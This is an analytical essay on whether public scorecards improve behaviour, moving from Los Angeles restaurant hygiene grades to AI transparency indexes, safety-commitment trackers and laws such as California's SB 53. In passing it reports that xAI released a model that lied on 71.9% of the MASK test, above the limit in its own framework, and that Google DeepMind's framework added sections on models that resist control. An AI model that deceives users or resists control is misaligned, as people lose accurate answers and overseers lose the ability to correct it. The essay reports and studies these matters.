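Jin and Leslie's model had a second problem. Their two comparisons suggest a *triple difference*, the difference-in-differences for food-borne illness minus the one for other digestive disorders. But they assumed that both kinds of illness followed the same trend in the comparison area, when one was falling and the other rising.

The error matters most when the comparison area is a good match for Los Angeles. In the rest of Southern California, food-borne admissions changed by −0.19 on a logarithmic scale (a fall of about 17%) and other digestive admissions by +0.09. The model replaced both numbers with their average, −0.05:

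(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29.

Allowing each illness its own trend gives

(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = +0.01.

The first calculation implies that grades cut food-borne admissions by about a quarter, and the second that they did nothing. (The published totals, −0.28 and +0.02, differ slightly because of rounding.)

Correcting this error alone did not remove the whole effect. When the analysis used the rest of California as the comparison and kept Jin and Leslie's list of diseases, compulsory grades still appeared to cut admissions by about 18%, but that comparison still included the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, another leading cause of food poisoning, the estimate fell to about 10% and could no longer be distinguished from zero. With Southern California as the comparison and data for 1993 to 2009, they estimated a 3% increase, with a 95% confidence interval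 from roughly a 14% fall to a 23% rise. Grades may still have prevented some illness, but the evidence no longer supports a 20% reduction.

### The reply and the question of spillover

In a reply in the same journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and Northern California, but acknowledged that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the grades had also improved hygiene in nearby counties, which would make those counties a poor comparison group.

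In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) responded by adding 1993 and 1994 to the baseline. They note that Jin and Leslie now considered results that allow separate trends "more trustworthy". The next table, converted from their estimates, shows how far admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles were above or below the level expected if they had followed those in the comparison area since 1993.

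| | Compared with Northern California | Compared with the rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | +28% | +8% |
| 1995 | +28% | +1% |
| 1996 | +23% | −1% |
| 1997 | +35% | −2% |
| 1998 | −8% | +4% |
| 1999 | −2% | −5% |

A study that starts in 1995 and compares Los Angeles with Northern California finds a large drop, but one that starts in 1993 finds that Los Angeles had only returned to about its 1993 level.

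The outbreak is a much more plausible explanation than spillover. The best evidence for spillover is the timing, since the gap with Northern California stayed wide until 1997 and closed in the year the grades arrived. But salmonella fell by 41% in Orange County that year and by only 20% in Los Angeles, so the spillover would have had to be about twice as strong as the direct effect. Handan-Nader and Ho add that the drop appeared across the region within the first quarter of 1998, although inspectors needed months to visit Los Angeles's roughly 20,000 restaurants. Reports of other food-borne diseases did not fall unusually in Los Angeles either.

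The randomised trial around Seattle eventually went ahead, measuring reported illnesses instead of hospital admissions. It had an 85% chance of detecting a 20% reduction and found no evidence of any health benefit. It tested a different grading system in a different place, so its result doesn't establish what happened in Los Angeles. Despite the criticism of the original finding, the website of the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, still reports that grading cut hospital admissions by 13% to 20%.

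### Inspectors and the A grade

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores. Scores rose after the grades began, but this could be because kitchens were cleaner or because inspectors were more lenient. Jin and Leslie saw signs of both. The distribution of scores was smooth before the grades, but afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90, the lowest score that earns an A. They thought inspectors were probably overlooking a violation to keep restaurants from getting a B. Yet deductions for building faults, such as poor ventilation, fell by 19%. Inspectors cannot easily ignore these faults, because a colleague may notice them on the next visit.

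A spike at 90 could also come from restaurants that do just enough to earn an A. *Mandatory Disclosure, Letter-Grade Systems, and Corruption* (Makofske, 2017) distinguishes this from inspector leniency using 140,163 inspections from 2014 to 2016. For eleven kinds of violation, inspectors deduct either 2 or 4 points depending on severity. Suppose a restaurant has one of these violations and has already lost 8 points. It will score 90 or 88, so the inspector's choice decides its grade. A slightly cleaner restaurant that has lost only 6 points will score 92 or 90 and get an A either way. Restaurants whose grade was at stake were 28% to 40% more likely to get the smaller deduction, although the cleaner restaurants should have been at least as likely to get it if inspectors considered only severity.

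The pattern held for all eleven kinds of violation, including improper hand washing, which costs almost nothing to avoid and which staff can easily hide during a visit. About two-thirds of the restaurants that got an A in this way did so only once in the two years, which would be odd if they were skilfully aiming for 90. Makofske estimated that inspectors had skewed as many as 5,921 scores (4.2% of the total).

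Two extra points in 4.2% of inspections would raise the average score by less than a tenth of a point, so this kind of favour could not explain the 4.4-point rise in 1998, although inspectors may also have left out violations altogether, which Makofske's method cannot detect. The extra points distort the letter grade much more than the average score, and the grade is the only part of the result that customers see in the window.

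Gan (2024), in *Essays in Public Economics and Urban Economics*, found that more than 94% of routine inspections in a later period resulted in an A. Restaurants whose A was probably inflated were more likely to have violations found after a complaint than restaurants that had earned theirs. Gan also identified a motive for inspectors to inflate grades. An owner who gets a B can request another inspection, and the same inspector must carry it out even though it does not count towards promotion. Inspectors who had recently done more of these repeat visits were more likely to inflate a grade to an A.

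In 2017 the county tried to make scoring stricter by deducting 3 extra points from any restaurant with two or more 4-point violations. A restaurant with two such violations and no others would score 89 instead of 92, unless the inspector recorded one of them as minor. Makofske (2025), in *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*, estimates that inspectors became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction where the new rule put a grade at stake. The inspectors whose choices shifted most when a grade was at stake seemed to be stricter in general, while some others often chose the smaller deduction whether or not it affected the grade.

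The same doubt applies to New York. Wong (2015) concluded from unannounced inspections that letter grades had made restaurants cleaner, but those inspections were part of the grading system.

### What to check in an AI scorecard

To tell whether a scorecard made AI companies safer, an evaluator needs measurements from well before its first edition. In Los Angeles, three years of earlier hospital data were not enough, because all three years were in the aftermath of the outbreak. A new scorecard has no earlier scores, but an evaluator can apply its criteria to archived company policies or test old models that are still available. The evaluator needs to use the same criteria for every date, and AI indexes do not guarantee that theirs stay the same.

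The evaluator should also look for unusual events in that earlier period. Suppose a company releases a faulty chatbot in March, complaints double, and campaigners respond with a scorecard in May. The company replaces the chatbot in June and complaints fall, as they probably would have without the scorecard. An evaluator who compared this company with others that had no such failure would attribute the whole recovery to the scorecard. A placebo test, which repeats the calculation for companies the scorecard left out or for a year before it existed, can help. If the evaluator finds an equally large "effect" in either case, something else is probably responsible. Spillover from the scorecard could also produce an effect at the omitted companies, but not in the earlier year.

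Finally, the evidence of improvement should come from someone other than the graders. A separate laboratory could measure how often each system fails on questions that neither the companies nor the graders have seen, or researchers could count harms that users report. If only the grades are available, an evaluator can look for scores that cluster just above a grade boundary and have a second team rescore those cases without knowing where the boundary lies. Finding no cluster does not prove that the graders are strict, since a grader who is lenient with everyone will not produce one.

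## The Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies tell the public about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that other products build on. Researchers at Stanford and several other universities publish it. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed how they gathered evidence before the 2024 edition, and changed both the set of companies and the questions before the 2025 edition, so the averages alone don't show that public scoring made companies more open for a year and then stopped working.

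Each edition has 100 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions about whether a company has published a particular piece of information. Some cover what went into the model, such as the amount of training data or the wages of the people who prepared it. Others cover the model itself, such as the risks the company tested for, and others cover what happens after release, such as which uses the company forbids. A company earns a point for publishing the information, whatever it shows.

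*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced the index to encourage developers to share more information and to track whether they are becoming more or less transparent. The index is therefore both an oversight intervention and the measure of that intervention's effect.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the evidence | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | Original 100 | 37 |
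| May 2024 | 14 | Companies wrote reports | Same 100 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies wrote reports, researchers wrote the other six | 9 unchanged, 91 new or altered | 41 |

In every edition, two researchers scored each answer independently, and companies could contest their scores before publication.

### Why scores rose in 2024

For the second edition, the researchers asked 19 companies to write reports answering the 100 questions, and 14 agreed. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) found in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* that these companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions each. Some of that information didn't meet the standard for a point, but the rest contributed 14.2 points to the average score of 57.9. Without those points, the average would have been 43.7, about 7 points above the 2023 figure.

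This is good evidence that asking produced disclosure. The information was not public when the researchers asked for it, and companies then published it in reports written to answer their questions or in documents updated during the process. Writer, which sells AI models to businesses, disclosed how many chips it had used for training, how long they ran and how much energy they used. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first *model card*, a standard summary of a model's properties and limits. Companies might have published some of this anyway, but 14 of them are unlikely to have answered the same questions in the same few months by coincidence. Bommasani and colleagues also write that transparency in the industry had been declining for several years, so the background trend was probably toward less disclosure.

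Other pressures may have helped. Some companies told the researchers they took part because their customers wanted more information, and several had promised the US government to publish reports on their models. The researchers' request gave companies a list of things to publish and a deadline, which may have mattered more to those that already had a reason to be open.

The evidence that low scores in 2023 shamed companies into disclosing more is much weaker. Bommasani and colleagues repeated a comparison from the second face-analysis audit, in which the companies named the year before did far better than the two newcomers. In the second edition of the transparency index, the six companies being scored for the first time averaged 57.5 when asked to disclose, about one point less than the eight from the first edition. However, the newcomers have no 2023 baseline, and they could read the first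 edition. It may have led them to disclose more too, which would hide an effect of public scoring. All 14 companies had also volunteered, and two from the first edition, Cohere and Inflection, declined to take part in the second.

Part of the rise may come from better measurement, because researchers who search for documents themselves can miss some. EleutherAI, a research group that releases open AI models, argued in October 2023 that the index's researchers had missed many. Its main example was BLOOM-Z, a freely downloadable model. The index recorded that nobody had disclosed who owned the computers that trained BLOOM-Z, although a paper linked from the model's documentation gave this information. EleutherAI scored BLOOM-Z at 85%, compared with 53% in the index.

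The critics had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, and some of their objections concerned the questions rather than missed documents. But if the 2023 search missed even a few documents per company, scores would have risen in 2024 even if no company had published anything new. The new method could also lower a score, because companies got no credit for published information they left out of their reports.

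Better-documented new models don't explain the rise. AI21, Meta and OpenAI were scored on the same model in both editions, and their average gain of 19 points equals the average for all eight returning companies. AI21 accounted for nearly all of the three companies' gain, rising 50 points, while Meta gained 6 and OpenAI 1. OpenAI's only new disclosure was an explanation that it had taken down an inaccurate tool for detecting machine-generated content. The response was therefore very uneven around the average of 16.6 newly answered questions.

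### Which companies the averages include

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported an average score of 40.7, down from 57.9. The researchers warned in their announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), that the criteria had changed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, later cited the fall from 58 to 40 as evidence that AI companies "grew less transparent", without adjusting for changes in the companies scored or the criteria.

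Only nine companies appear in both editions. The next table gives their published scores, except for some 2024 scores, which are calculated from the 2025 score and the reported change.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
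| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| **Total** | **498** | **443** | **−55** |
| **Average** | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** |

The five companies that dropped out after 2024 had averaged 62.6. The four that joined in 2025 averaged 21.5: DeepSeek scored 32, Alibaba 26, and Midjourney and xAI 14 each. The whole fall therefore has three parts:

- Losing the five companies that dropped out lowered the average from 57.9 to 55.3, or by 2.6 points.
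- Lower scores at the nine returning companies took it from 55.3 to 49.2, or by 6.1 points.
- Adding the four new companies took it from 49.2 to 40.7, or by 8.5 points.

−2.6 − 6.1 − 8.5 = −17.2.

Almost two-thirds of the fall is a *composition effect*, a change in an average caused by a change in who is included. The like-for-like fall is about 6 points, not the 18 suggested by the rounded figures of 58 and 40.

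Even the average fall of 6 points depends heavily on individual companies. It would be almost 11 points without IBM and just over 2 without Mistral. However, seven of the nine companies scored lower, and the median change was also a fall of 6 points.

Six companies appear in all three editions. Their average score rose from 36 in 2023 to 54 in the second edition, then fell to 43 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025, while AI21 rose from 25 to 66 over the same period.

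### Which questions the researchers asked

Even for the same companies, the 2025 scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, because the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, and the researchers had rewritten, split or merged older ones to produce another 36. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To get credit for a test that outsiders could repeat, it now had to publish the code and the questions.

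Some changes made points easier to earn. Companies had to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all. If a supplier held the information, such as the energy use of a rented data centre, a company could usually earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. The new criteria probably lowered scores overall, but nobody knows by how much, so the 6-point fall could reflect less disclosure, stricter criteria or both.

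Asking companies both sets of questions in the year of the change would have separated the effect of the new questions from changes in what companies disclosed. Researchers could still score the 2024 reports by the 2025 criteria, because the reports are public. But this would make the 2024 reports look worse than they should, because researchers had not yet asked companies the new questions.

When Mistral's score fell 37 points from 2024 to 2025, the model, the writer of the report and the questions had all changed. In 2024 Mistral wrote its own report about Mistral 7B, a model that anyone could download. In 2025 it submitted no report, so the researchers wrote one about Mistral Medium 3, which the company did not release for download. Bommasani and colleagues had warned in 2024 that companies allowed to choose which model to report on might pick their most transparent one.

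There is more direct evidence that some companies became less open. Wan and colleagues compared answers on the same subjects and found several cases where a company had stopped giving information:

- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 gave the amount of training data, computation and energy behind its 2024 model, but none of these for its 2025 model.
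- Meta gave the number of chips used to train Llama 2. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours but not the number, and it published no technical report.

These companies had stopped publishing the same facts about newer models, though they had not deleted their earlier disclosures. This makes a background trend towards secrecy more plausible. Wan and colleagues connect the trend with the technology's growing commercial value. Google, for example, told them that publishing the amount of computation it used could help competitors work out its methods.

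### Whether taking part raises scores

In 2025, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54.1, and the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25.0. Taking part might have raised scores, or companies that were already more open might have been more willing to take part.

The best evidence that taking part raises scores comes from 2025, when companies responded to the first scores the researchers sent them. On average, each company corrected, clarified or added to its answers on 18.9 indicators, and its score rose by 9.7 points. The companies, models and questions stayed the same and the exchange took only weeks, so the background trend can't explain much of the rise. A few of the score changes came from the researchers making their own scoring more consistent. Some points also went to companies that had misunderstood a question or phrased an answer badly, so the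 public learned less than the 9.7-point rise suggests.

Practice at answering may also raise scores. In 2025, for the first time, the researchers gave companies a sample answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the sample's format. That alone can't account for IBM's 95 points, because IBM was also the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to recreate it, and the only one to give outsiders, such as auditors, access to it.

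Wan and colleagues also tested whether the companies that wrote reports were more open to begin with. They picked six indicators that a company can meet only by releasing something anyone could find, such as the model itself or its terms of use, so writing a report should make little difference to these scores. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of 6, and the others averaged 3.5.

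How much of the 29-point gap prior openness explains depends on whether we use the absolute or the relative difference between the groups. The absolute difference of 1.1 out of 6 is 18 percentage points, which would be more than half of the gap if it held for all 100 indicators. In relative terms, 4.6 is 31% more than 3.5, and raising the lower group's 25 points by 31% adds only about 8. Either way, prior openness seems to explain part of the gap and the reports themselves another part. The estimate is very rough, especially since all 13 companies met at least two of the six indicators.

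The companies that stopped writing their own reports also account for much of the fall since 2024. All nine returning companies wrote one in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, and these two lost 42 of the 55 points in the table. The average for the other seven fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. This doesn't prove that the missing reports lowered the scores, because a company that has decided to disclose less might also decline to write a report. Anthropic, which did discuss its score with the researchers in 2025, lost only 5 points.

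Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that the share of companies agreeing to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer. If companies disclose because they are asked to, this drop limits what the index can achieve, even if its scoring remains just as strict.

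### The European code of practice

Companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also scored higher in 2025. The code sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The eight signatories averaged 45.0 and the other five companies 33.8, a gap of 11.2 points. Most of that gap comes from IBM, without which the signatories would average 37.9 and lead by about 4 points.

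The dates make it unlikely that signing caused the difference. The code appeared midway through the scoring, after companies had written their reports, and the EU could not impose penalties until August 2026. Wan and colleagues believe the code had not affected how much companies disclosed. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, leads the index and helped write the code, so he had some reason to hope it had. Companies that already published more could also sign more easily. Non-signatories are a poor comparison group for measuring the law's effect, because the AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, whether or not it has signed.

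A later edition could provide a better test of the law's effect. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expect this to raise scores from 2026. They aligned the 2025 indicators with the EU's template for these summaries, so researchers could check whether each company's scores on training data rise faster than its scores on subjects the law does not cover. But no 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

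Companies still rarely disclose some kinds of information voluntarily. In 2025, only IBM and Writer published how much computation they used in training. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency* that companies should have to publish how much computing power they use, which they already track.

### Disclosure and safety

A higher score on the index does not mean a safer product. AI21's score rose from 25 to 75 between 2023 and 2024, although the model under review stayed the same. Publishing a model's energy use or the working conditions of the people who prepared its data is useful, but it doesn't change how the model answers a dangerous question.

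A company can have a higher total score than another while disclosing less about safety. In 2025 Writer scored 72 and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI met 60% of the indicators on risks and 80% of those on measures to reduce them, while Writer met 40% of each. Writer's lead came largely from describing how it built its model and who used it. Anyone using the index as evidence about safety should at least separate the indicators on risks and measures to reduce them from the rest.

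Even the indicators on risk give credit for publishing results, whatever those results are. A company that tests its model for dangerous behaviour and publishes alarming findings gets the same point as one that publishes reassuring findings. This is sensible for a transparency index, because companies would otherwise have a reason to hide bad news. EleutherAI objected that the index rewards long documents about possible harms, and compared this to calling a gun maker transparent because it hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries. It expected large companies to raise their scores by hiring people to write such documents. The index's founders had also acknowledged the risk of this kind of gaming.

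Under the stricter 2025 questions, companies published little about whether their precautions work. Eight of the 13 companies listed the precautions they had trained into their models, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well these worked. No company published enough for outsiders to repeat such tests.

Disclosure can still lead to safer products if customers, regulators or researchers act on it. Customers can choose another model because of a published test result, and regulators can enforce a published security policy. Wan and colleagues report that eight of the 13 companies now describe how they protect their models from theft, and that some did so for the first time because of the index. The earlier study of promises to the White House found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about this by the end of 2024. Someone would have to test the protections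 to learn whether any model became harder to steal.

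## Scoring AI companies on their safety promises

The transparency index rewards companies for publishing information. Other researchers score companies on whether they have kept their safety promises. The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on outside testing, watermarks for AI-generated images and protecting models from theft. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later.

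In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had met them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 54% (the journal's online abstract gives 52%). Companies scored worst on protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, with an average of 17%. A low score may only mean that a company didn't disclose its protections, because the companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how.

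These scores cannot show that signing changed anything. They have no baseline from before the promises and no comparison group, since all 16 companies signed. The automated part of the search also covered company actions from the start of 2023, so a practice that began in March could count towards a promise made in July.

Earlier signatories tended to score higher. The first seven included most of the largest developers, which probably had more safety work to report anyway, so the higher scores may not mean that companies improve the longer they are committed.

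The companies' own accounts don't settle the question either. In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, asked signatories what they had done. Amazon (2025) replied that it continued to invest in safety in line with the commitments, but did not say what it would have done without them. In the same collection, Google described its practices as building on work that began in 2014. It listed its signature on another set of promises, made in Seoul, as evidence that it had kept its promise to share information.

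Apple signed later than the other companies, which might allow a slightly better test. Researchers could use archived documents to score all the companies as of July 2023 and again just before Apple signed, then use Apple's change to estimate the background trend. But one company is a weak comparison group, and Apple had its own reasons to change because it was about to launch a generative AI product.

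### The Seoul pledge and its deadline

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised not to "develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set. Four more companies joined later.

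The deadline seems to have led more companies to publish safety frameworks. In August 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, analysed three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, METR (2025) listed twelve, although xAI's was still a draft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, companies announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025. If both counts cover the same twelve, at least seven appeared between January and March, around the deadline. Companies might have published some of these eventually without a deadline. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have caused it.

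The list stopped growing after March, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) names the same twelve companies in December. Eight signatories had no framework for severe risks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that two of them had published something related: IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), had published nothing similar.

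On 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group the Midas Project announced that ten of the 16 original signatories had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge. The press release, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), named Meta, xAI and Mistral among them. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

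xAI is the clearest case of a late company that then published. Its February draft consisted largely of placeholders. It set itself a new deadline of 10 May for the final version and missed it, and the Midas Project publicised the delay, as Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported. In July it drew more criticism for releasing its Grok 4 model with no safety report, the subject of Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. A fuller framework appeared in August.

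Publicity may have led xAI to publish its framework sooner, but it did not have the same effect on the others. Seven of the original 16 signatories had no finished framework in March 2025, and xAI was the only company among the seven to publish one by December. These seven may have been the least willing to publish, so this doesn't show how well publicity would work on a typical company.

xAI's final version was also weaker than the draft in some ways. In February xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that by August xAI said only that it "may" give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. The company had also changed "would" to "may" in several other places.

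The August framework did contain one clear limit, which was that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. It later released another model that scored 49%.

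In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which grades AI companies, nevertheless recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", relying on xAI's own survey answers.

The frameworks look weaker when scored on their content than when counted. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, rates the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies could promise much more by copying their peers, since one that matched the best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

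### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts grades companies from A to F in six areas, including risk assessment, whistleblower protection and plans for keeping control of AI that surpasses humans. A company's overall score is the average across the six areas, with an A worth 4 points and an F worth 0.

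The first edition, in late 2024, had seven reviewers and graded six companies. The Future of Life Institute revised the indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), so the table starts with that edition and follows the same six companies through the winter edition and the *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
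| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Zhipu / Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| **Average of the six** | **1.57** | **1.74** | **1.63** |
| Companies graded | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Indicators | 33 | 35 | 37 |

Many of these changes are too small to interpret. OpenAI's grade dropped in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, taking it below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The reviewers also changed, and only four served on all three panels. If one of seven reviewers is replaced by someone who marks every company a full grade higher, every score rises by about 0.14, which is larger than four of the six changes among the top three companies. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the average of the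 grades given by the four continuing reviewers.

DeepSeek was first scored in July 2025. Its score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, though its main shortcoming, the lack of a published framework, remained throughout. The December reviewers commended safety practices that Chinese law requires, which may account for some of the temporary rise.

A company can also score points by cooperating with the institute. One indicator is whether it answered the index's survey. Another, added in December 2025, is whether it endorsed the institute's own campaign to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

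Completing the survey is certainly a response to the index, since the survey exists only because of it. The December edition credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with completing it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement, said five companies had taken part "for the first time", but OpenAI and xAI had done so before. Meta joined in 2026, when xAI stopped. Meta's score rose by 0.22 in the edition it joined, and xAI's fell by 0.52 in the one it left. As with the transparency index, the answers may have changed the scores, or a change in a company's attitude to safety may have affected both its participation and its score.

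The best evidence that companies responded to the index beyond answering its survey concerns whistleblowing. In July 2025 the index urged Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full whistleblowing policies, as OpenAI had. By December, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its policy soon. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, cited Google's disclosure as an improvement. The timing suggests that the index probably had some effect. But California enacted a law with whistleblower protections between the two editions, and OpenAI had published its policy before the index asked for one, after the press exposed restrictive clauses in its staff agreements.

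Other progress is harder to attribute to the index. In December the institute listed Meta's publication of a safety framework as a highlight, but METR had listed that framework in March, four months before the July edition. xAI published its framework the month after the institute told it in the index to improve its draft, but the company had already promised a final version for May. In the July edition, the institute also asked Zhipu and DeepSeek to publish frameworks, and neither had done so by June 2026.

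In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark says the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may be right, but he has an interest in saying so, and dated internal documents from a company would be better evidence. Axios also notes that several panel members are prominent critics of current AI development. Mistral, which came last in 2026, objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards.

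Two raters can also judge the same revision differently. Google DeepMind issued version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025. It added sections on manipulation and on models that resist control, but SaferAI lowered its score on several criteria because the wording had become vaguer. The previous version gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research, while the new one refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Version 3.0 also lets the company justify a release by comparing the risk it adds with the risk competitors' models already pose. The index's panel, however, raised Google DeepMind's grade for safety frameworks from D+ to C+ between July and December.

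### The legal deadlines

In 2025 and 2026, companies faced pressure from governments as well as from the scorecards. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings estimates that it covers five to eight companies. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act will impose duties similar to California's from January 2027. The table lists the deadlines alongside what companies did.

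| Deadline or event | What companies did around that time |
|---|---|
| February 2025: Seoul deadline | At least nine more frameworks existed by March than METR had analysed in August 2024 |
| July 2025: the EU publishes its code | No new company published a framework by December, though several revised theirs |
| 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53 | As above |
| 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic published a separate framework for the law shortly before, and xAI updated its own on 30 December |
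| August 2026: the EU can impose penalties | OpenAI published a framework for both laws on 28 May, and a new xAI version took effect on 30 June |
| 1 January 2027: the RAISE Act takes effect | Too early to tell |

Twelve companies had frameworks about six months before SB 53 became law, so the laws taking effect cannot have caused the first wave. EU officials were already drafting the code, and some companies may have been trying to influence or get ahead of the rules, but the Seoul deadline fits the timing much better.

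The law explains the documents that appeared around the turn of 2026 better than the scorecards do. xAI dated its framework two days before the Californian law took effect and states that it complies with that law (xAI, 2025). OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as both the document that California requires and its public summary for the EU code. *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* (Marchetti, 2026) points out that it came five months after the Californian date but about ten weeks before EU enforcement. The European deadline may therefore have mattered more to its timing. There is no comparable evidence that any scorecard led a company to produce a framework.

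By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published and updated frameworks, while Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which the Californian law does not appear to cover, had published none. But the first five already had frameworks before the law, so most of this difference predates it. Mistral is subject to EU law and may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

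The index's grades for safety frameworks allow a rough difference-in-differences estimate. Five American companies are the treated group, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are the comparison group. The July 2025 grades are the baseline because the panel finished them before the governor signed the law.

| Average grade for safety frameworks | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five American companies | 1.58 | 1.94 | +0.36 |
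| Zhipu and DeepSeek | 0.00 | 0.35 | +0.35 |

The estimated effect of the law is only 0.01 of a grade point. However, the whole rise in the comparison group comes from Zhipu, which went from F to D- without publishing a framework. The institute says Zhipu's rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. If Zhipu had stayed at F, the estimate would have been +0.36, which would still include the effects of the EU code, the scorecards and the changes to the panel. With two comparison companies and such coarse grades, the data cannot separate these causes.

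Requiring a company to publish a safety framework doesn't necessarily lead it to make stronger promises. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Gallagher says that Anthropic's compliance framework is much thinner than its voluntary policy and sets risk levels without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI (2026) says that its older, voluntary framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Someone who scored only the new legal documents might conclude that these companies had become less careful, but leaving those documents out might miss the commitments that a court can enforce.

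### Promises that companies withdrew

Anthropic changed its voluntary policy soon afterwards. It had promised to pause if a model reached a dangerous level of ability before the necessary safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which METR's *Published company policies* dates to February 2026, removed the promise to pause unilaterally.

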